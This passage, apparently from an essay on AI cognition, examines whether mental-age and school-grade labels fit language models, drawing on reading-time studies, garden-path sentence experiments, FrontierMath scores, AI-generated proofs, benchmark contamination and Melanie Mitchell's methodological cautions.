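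Gopnik is right about where most of a model's knowledge comes from, and her view fits well with the idea that a model's words inherit their reference from the people who wrote its training text. Her view is less convincing about what models can do. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 played a game like rock-paper-scissors and did better than the human players. It changed how many steps ahead it reasoned to suit each opponent, which a library cannot do. Children also learn most of what they know about history or distant countries from other people, and we don't conclude that they don't understand it. But unlike a text-only chatbot, children can check much of what they hear by looking, touching and trying things.

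### The problem with mental ages

A mental age is the age at which a typical child gets a given score. It is useful because children acquire many abilities in roughly the same order. A teacher who learns that a child has a mental age of eight can expect the child to manage most of what seven-year-olds do and little of what twelve-year-olds do. Suppose a test has four tasks, each of which most children can do by a certain age:

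| Age by which most children pass | Typical eight-year-old | Model |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | pass | fail |
| 6 | pass | pass |
| 8 | pass | pass |
| 10 | fail | pass |

The model and a typical eight-year-old both get three out of four, which gives the model a mental age of eight. Predictions based on that figure would be wrong about both the easiest task and the hardest. A mental age is informative only if the model acquires abilities in the same order as children, and the evidence from Pythia and BabyLM gives little reason to assume that it does.

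Kosinski's age labels have this problem, and they also depend on how he scored the test. GPT-3.5 went from the level of a nine-year-old to failing most of the tasks when the scoring changed. GPT-5 would have an adult's mental age on the standard false-belief task, where it avoids a bias that adults have, but a small child's on the story about the flower on the chest, where it earned no points. The average might be about ten, but ten-year-olds don't have this combination of abilities.

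## Comparisons with adult readers and experts

Giving a model a mental age compares it with a typical child. Companies and commentators now more often compare models with educated adults, as when OpenAI's chief executive likened a new model to an expert with a PhD. These comparisons are usually based on results such as exam scores and solved problems. Reading experiments come closer to comparing the processes behind the results, because they show which words cause difficulty and what people do next.

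### Looking back at the suspect

"The suspect sent the file deserves further investigation" seems ungrammatical until the reader works out that somebody sent the file to the suspect. Psychologists call this a garden-path sentence because its beginning leads the reader to the wrong interpretation. People slow down at "deserves" and often look back.

According to surprisal theory, this difficulty comes entirely from the word being hard to predict. A word's surprisal is

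surprisal = −log₂ P(word, given the words before it)

A word with a probability of 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits, and each halving of the probability adds another bit. Researchers can test the theory with probabilities from language models.

In *Eye movements reveal a dissociation between prediction and structural processing difficulty*, Timkey, Huang and colleagues (2026) recorded the eye movements of 368 English speakers and took surprisal values from 409 models, counting copies of the same model from different stages of training. They estimated how much each bit of surprisal slows a reader on ordinary sentences from news and fiction, then used that estimate to predict how people would read garden-path sentences. The table shows how much harder the garden-path sentences were than clear versions such as "The suspect who was sent the file deserves further investigation", averaged over three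 kinds of sentence.

| Extra difficulty | People, at "deserves" | Closest model | People, at the next word | Closest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time on the word, if the eyes then move forward | 17 ms | 12 ms | 16 ms | 12 ms |
| How often the eyes go back | 92% more | 8% more | 102% more | 21% more |
| Time before moving on, if the eyes go back | 313 ms | 29 ms | 584 ms | 29 ms |

The models predicted forward reading fairly well and rereading very badly. Even at the most favourable rate, 12.4 ms per bit, the ambiguity would have to raise the surprisal of the next word, "deserves", by about 34 bits to explain the rereading there, making the word about 17 billion times less probable. The highest surprisal the same model gave to any word in the experimental sentences was 25 bits.

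A curved relation between surprisal and time doesn't explain the results either. When readers looked back just after a word with a surprisal of 12 to 15 bits, they took 802 ms to move on in ordinary sentences and 1,840 ms in garden-path sentences. No rule that depends on surprisal alone can predict both times.

Timkey and colleagues conclude that predicting words and repairing a mistaken interpretation are different processes, and that surprisal accounts for only the first. Their finding concerns the models' output probabilities, so it doesn't show that the models misunderstand the sentences or lack any internal process resembling repair.

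Larger models consistently did worse, though all the models were research models such as GPT-2 and Pythia, not current chatbots. *The Inverse Scaling Effect of Pre-Trained Language Model Surprisal* (Oh, Zhu and Schuler, 2025) found the same trend in studies of natural reading, even with models whose training text barely overlapped with the passages that people read. *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Reading Time Best* (Michaelov and Levy, 2026) suggests a reason. Reading times seem to follow simple statistics about short runs of words, and a powerful model has learned far more than those, so getting better at predicting text can make a model less like a human reader.

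*Why are language models less surprised than humans?* (2026) investigates whether people are more surprised than models because they can keep fewer interpretations in mind at once. Timkey and colleagues included models that could hold from one to 1,000 analyses of a sentence, and the gap in surprise remained whatever the number.

### Did the man hunt the deer?

Reading times measure a reader's effort but don't show whether the reader understood the sentence. In *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled*, Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025) asked people and models the same questions about sentences such as "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods". One question was whether the man hunted the deer. The researchers counted "no" as correct, which is a little strict, because the sentence leaves this open and a reader could think he probably did.

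People answered 37% of such questions correctly, while the best model, OpenAI's o1-preview, averaged 78%. But the test conditions favoured the model, because people saw one word at a time, for 400 ms each, and could not look back, whereas the model was given the whole sentence at once and some worked examples.

The pattern of mistakes is more informative than the scores. People did better when the sentence began with "The deer ran into the woods", and much better when a child ran into the woods instead of a deer. Most models showed the same effects, and larger models came closer to people in which questions they tended to get wrong. So larger models resemble people less than smaller models do in reading times, but more in errors. People and models may make the same errors without parsing sentences the same way, because both could have learned from text about hunting that a man hunting near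 a deer is probably hunting the deer.

For models that write out their reasoning, the number of tokens produced before answering is another measure of effort. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) found that models used more tokens on problems that took people longer, after allowing for the length of the problem. (Abductive reasoning means inferring the best explanation of some facts.) With made-up words, the match largely disappears. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) found it for OpenAI's o4-mini but not for reasoning models in general. Even a close match would be weak evidence that people and models use the same method, because some problems need more steps than others whatever the method, just as a long maze takes a person, a rat or a robot more time than a short one.

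### From preschooler to PhD

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known comparison of models to school years in *From GPT-4 to AGI*, a 2024 essay in Situational Awareness. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made another at the launch of GPT-5 in August 2025, as the BBC reported in *OpenAI claims GPT-5 model boosts ChatGPT to 'PhD level'*.

| Model | Aschenbrenner | Altman |
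|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | preschooler | |
| GPT-3 (2020) | elementary-school pupil | high-school student |
| GPT-4 (2023) | smart high-school student | college student |
| GPT-5 (2025) | | PhD-level expert |

Altman and Aschenbrenner rated GPT-3 at levels several school years apart. Altman was describing what the models "felt" like to talk to, while Aschenbrenner relied on impressive examples and exam results, such as GPT-4 beating most high-school students on the SAT. Aschenbrenner called the comparison "difficult and flawed" and admitted that GPT-4 was uneven. But he also used it to argue that another jump of the same size by 2027 could produce models able to do an AI researcher's work. Lawfare called the high-school label the first leap of faith in his argument.

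Carissa Véliz, of the Institute for Ethics in AI, told the BBC that the launch of GPT-5 might be "mostly marketing" and that such systems can only mimic human reasoning. Her remark about marketing is a fair comment on the label, but her claim about mimicry needs evidence about the models, not just about the motives of the people selling them.

"PhD-level" is an odd description of a test score, because universities award the degree for an original contribution to one narrow subject, not for answering hard questions about many. If the label is meant literally, exam results are little evidence for it compared with new discoveries.

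### Proofs that nobody had written down

Mathematics gives the clearest record of both. FrontierMath is a set of problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, ranging from advanced undergraduate exercises to questions that challenge Fields Medal winners. In 2024 the leading models solved less than 2% of them. By the end of 2025 the best score was 40.7%, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the score had reached 94% by September 2026. Todd, who is more bullish about AI than most, had predicted 32% by the end of the year.

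Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes a competition at MIT between o4-mini and about forty strong mathematics students and subject experts. The humans worked in eight teams and had four and a half hours and internet access to answer 23 questions. The model beat the average team but solved fewer problems than all the teams combined. Models have improved a lot since then.

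Every FrontierMath problem has a definite answer, such as a whole number or a matrix, so that grading is easy. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* argues that finding such answers takes different skills from writing proofs, which are most of what mathematicians produce. A solver can sometimes guess the right number from a pattern, without the complete argument that a proof requires.

AI models now write new proofs too. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The corners of a square with sides of length 1 give four such pairs, and squashing the square until one diagonal also has length 1 gives five. Erdős conjectured that, as points are added, the maximum eventually grows only very slightly faster than the number of points. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved this. In Quanta Magazine's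 *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), the mathematician Steven Strogatz says the solution joined two parts of mathematics in a way that hadn't really been tried.

In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, along with a version that a computer can check. The result implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly improving on the standard approximate methods is as hard as solving some of the hardest problems in computer science. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson quotes Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, as saying that the proof invents a completely new construction.

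A model could not have recalled either of these proofs, because no text contained them, whereas it could in principle pass a law exam by recalling the answers. Proofs are also hard to get right by accident, since each step has to follow from earlier ones.

They show less about how the model found them. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, is reminded of EURISKO, an early program by Doug Lenat. EURISKO combined mathematical ideas by the hundred, and a person had to pick out the few interesting combinations. Mitchell told Quanta Magazine that she considers the unit distance result creative, but she would like to know how many wrong approaches the model tried and how it recognised the right one.

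Some newer tests address part of this. Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* presents 68 Erdős problems that were still open in August 2026, each written in a form that a computer can check. Because the problems were open, a model can't look up the answers. It also has to prove or disprove them within a fixed budget, so it can't try combinations forever.

### Leaked questions and missing diagrams

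Most exam questions have known answers, so contamination, the leaking of test questions into the training text, can inflate a model's score. Suppose that 40 of the 100 questions in a medical exam leaked, and that a model gets all of those right but only half of the other 60. It scores 70, but would score 50 on a new exam of the same difficulty. People outside the company that trained the model cannot make this correction unless they know which questions leaked.

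New questions avoid that problem, but a model can still use shortcuts to answer them. Mitchell describes a system that was good at answering questions about diagrams in scientific papers. It could still do the task when researchers asked the same questions without the diagrams, because something in the wording revealed the answers.

Her favourite precedent is Clever Hans, a horse in Germany in the early 1900s that answered sums by tapping a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans failed when he couldn't see the questioner or when the questioner didn't know the answer. Questioners unconsciously signalled when Hans reached the right number of taps, and he had learned to read the signal.

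Controls like Pfungst's are central to Mitchell's position. She calls AI an "alien" intelligence and wants researchers to study it as psychologists study babies and animals, who can't explain themselves either. This would involve varying the questions, looking inside the system, repeating other people's experiments, and publishing failures. She says she never had to take a course in experimental method and that her department didn't offer one.

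### What an exam score predicts

Even with no leaks and no shortcuts, an exam can measure different things in people and in models. Psychologists say that a test has measurement invariance across two groups if equally able members of either group have the same chance of getting each question right:

P(correct, given ability and group) = P(correct, given ability)

These invented scores show what goes wrong without it. One column is for recalling legal rules, and the other for noticing what a client has left out.

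| | Recalling rules | Noticing what is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate A | 60 | 55 |
| Graduate B | 75 | 70 |
| Graduate C | 90 | 85 |
| Model | 95 | 40 |

Among the graduates, the second score is always five points below the first, so an examiner can save time by testing only recall. For the model, this method predicts a second score of 90 and is wrong by 50 points, because a model's skills need not be correlated as people's are. *Invited talk cognitive capability evaluation*, notes on a 2025 talk by Mitchell, makes the same complaint about bar exams, since passing one isn't the same as practising law.

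Checking for invariance requires many test-takers. Thousands of law graduates sit an exam each year, but there are only a few leading models, and many of them learned from much the same text. Researchers can still ask whether people and models find the same questions hard, as Amouyal and colleagues did. The six kinds of sentence they tested fell in much the same order of difficulty for all their models as for people. This is reassuring, but the test was narrow, and GPT-5 failed on the story of the flower on the chest, which looks easy to people.

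Such uneven profiles undermine school-grade labels as well as mental ages. Mitchell says that a chatbot can write a coherent short story and then fail in weird ways when someone asks about it. People's abilities are uneven too, but employers have a lifetime's experience of which weaknesses to expect in people. They have much less experience with models, and it goes out of date with each new version.

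### Tasks and jobs

In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton predicted that AI would take over radiologists' work within about five years. Mitchell points out that ten years later there is a shortage of radiologists, although AI systems beat doctors on tests of reading scans. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) summarises an August report that AI has transformed the job but not eliminated it. Mitchell thinks it is almost a fallacy to infer that a system can do a job because it can do the tasks people associate with the job.

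Part of the gap arises because errors accumulate over many steps. If a job consists of 20 steps, and a system gets each one right 95% of the time with independent errors, it will get all 20 right only about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). A person may be no more reliable at each step, but often notices mistakes and goes back to fix them. Current models can do this too, so the calculation applies only to mistakes that the system doesn't catch. The other part of the gap arises because many jobs include deciding what needs doing, while tests usually supply the question.

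Forecasting is a useful comparison because people do it for a living and because the outcomes of future events can't be in a model's training text. In 2025 the forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) changes his mind. On 20 August a program led the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament, and programs held five of the top ten places. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) writes that AI now equals or beats the best human forecasters on traditional questions, such as who will win an election. He lists other kinds of question that researchers still have to test, including how one event would change the chance of another.

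Mathematicians' work is also changing quickly. According to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, 25% of new mathematics preprints in August 2026 acknowledged some use of AI, up from 4% in April, and 6% credited it with a substantial contribution to the research. These figures are better evidence about a profession than any exam score, but they describe people working with models, not models doing the whole job.

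### Tests that sceptics set

The strongest argument against this caution is that sceptics have underestimated models before. Aschenbrenner gives the example of MATH, a set of competition problems from 2021. The best models at the time solved about 5%, and its creators wrote that strong performance would probably need new algorithms. Models reached 50% within about a year and over 90% by 2024. Scientific American took the first FrontierMath scores, below 2%, as a sign that the models couldn't reason. A speaker on Epoch AI's *Epoch After Hours*, recorded before the unit distance result, said that models had never offered an idea worth taking seriously about a deep open problem.

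Todd scored 18 months of forecasts and found that nearly everyone had expected too little, including superforecasters, the people with the best record at predicting world events. The main exception was company leaders, who were only slightly too optimistic.

Given this record, a failure by this year's models is poor evidence of a permanent limit. Anyone who counted failures on hard problems as evidence against understanding should also count solving them as evidence in its favour, unless the failures were never the real reason for their view.

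The record doesn't refute Mitchell, though, because she mainly argues about how to interpret a score and doesn't predict that scores will stop rising. She is less convincing when she suggests that success in mathematics may resemble Deep Blue's 1997 chess victory over Garry Kasparov, which did not lead to success in other fields. Deep Blue could only play chess, while general-purpose models also write software and make forecasts. She makes a better point when she says that a mathematician or a computer can tell whether a proof works, but many questions in science and ordinary work have no equally clear test. Progress on those questions is harder to achieve and to measure.

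### Methods that people don't use

People are tempted to assume that a fluent chatbot has a human mind. Mitchell's first principle is to be aware of this temptation, and in her talk she gave the example of a monkey's "smile", which is actually a grimace of fear. The opposite mistake is anthropocentric bias, treating the human way of doing something as the only real way, so that a system that uses a different method is judged to lack the ability.

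One example of this mistake is arguing that a model can't really add because it combines an estimate with a separate calculation of the last digit. Another is arguing that a model can't really read because its surprisal values don't predict where readers look back. The bias can also lead people to take a failure as evidence that a model lacks an ability when, as Millière and Buckner note, something unrelated may have caused the failure.

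People were surely right to say that the horse Clever Hans couldn't do arithmetic. The problem was that his method gave the right answer only when someone nearby already knew it, not that the method was unusual. If he had tapped out correct answers to sums that nobody present could do, it would have been unreasonable to deny that he could add, even if psychologists couldn't explain how he did it. A method should be judged by how widely it works, and the same test applies to people's methods.

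A model may produce an expert's results without having an expert's understanding. Strogatz distinguishes solving problems from building theories, which involves inventing the concepts that make problems worth posing. An expert can usually also explain why a proof works, say which assumptions it could do without, and spot the flaw in a similar argument that fails. A teacher checks for these abilities when a student may have memorised a solution, and researchers can test a model for them too. Further success on the original problem would not replace such tests.

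Mathematics is also a special case for the meaning of words. The mathematical meaning of "prime" consists largely of the inferences the word allows, and nobody has to see or touch a prime to understand it. A model that proves new theorems about primes therefore has much of the concept, in the conceptual-role sense, and its lack of sight and touch hardly matters. "Kettle" is different, because an expert on kettles has boiled water in one. This contrast may be less sharp than it looks. Mitchell cites George Lakoff and Rafael Núñez, who argue that mathematical ideas grow out of bodily experience. If they are right, a person's idea of distance comes partly from walking and reaching, and the model that disproved Erdős's conjecture about distances did so without that experience.
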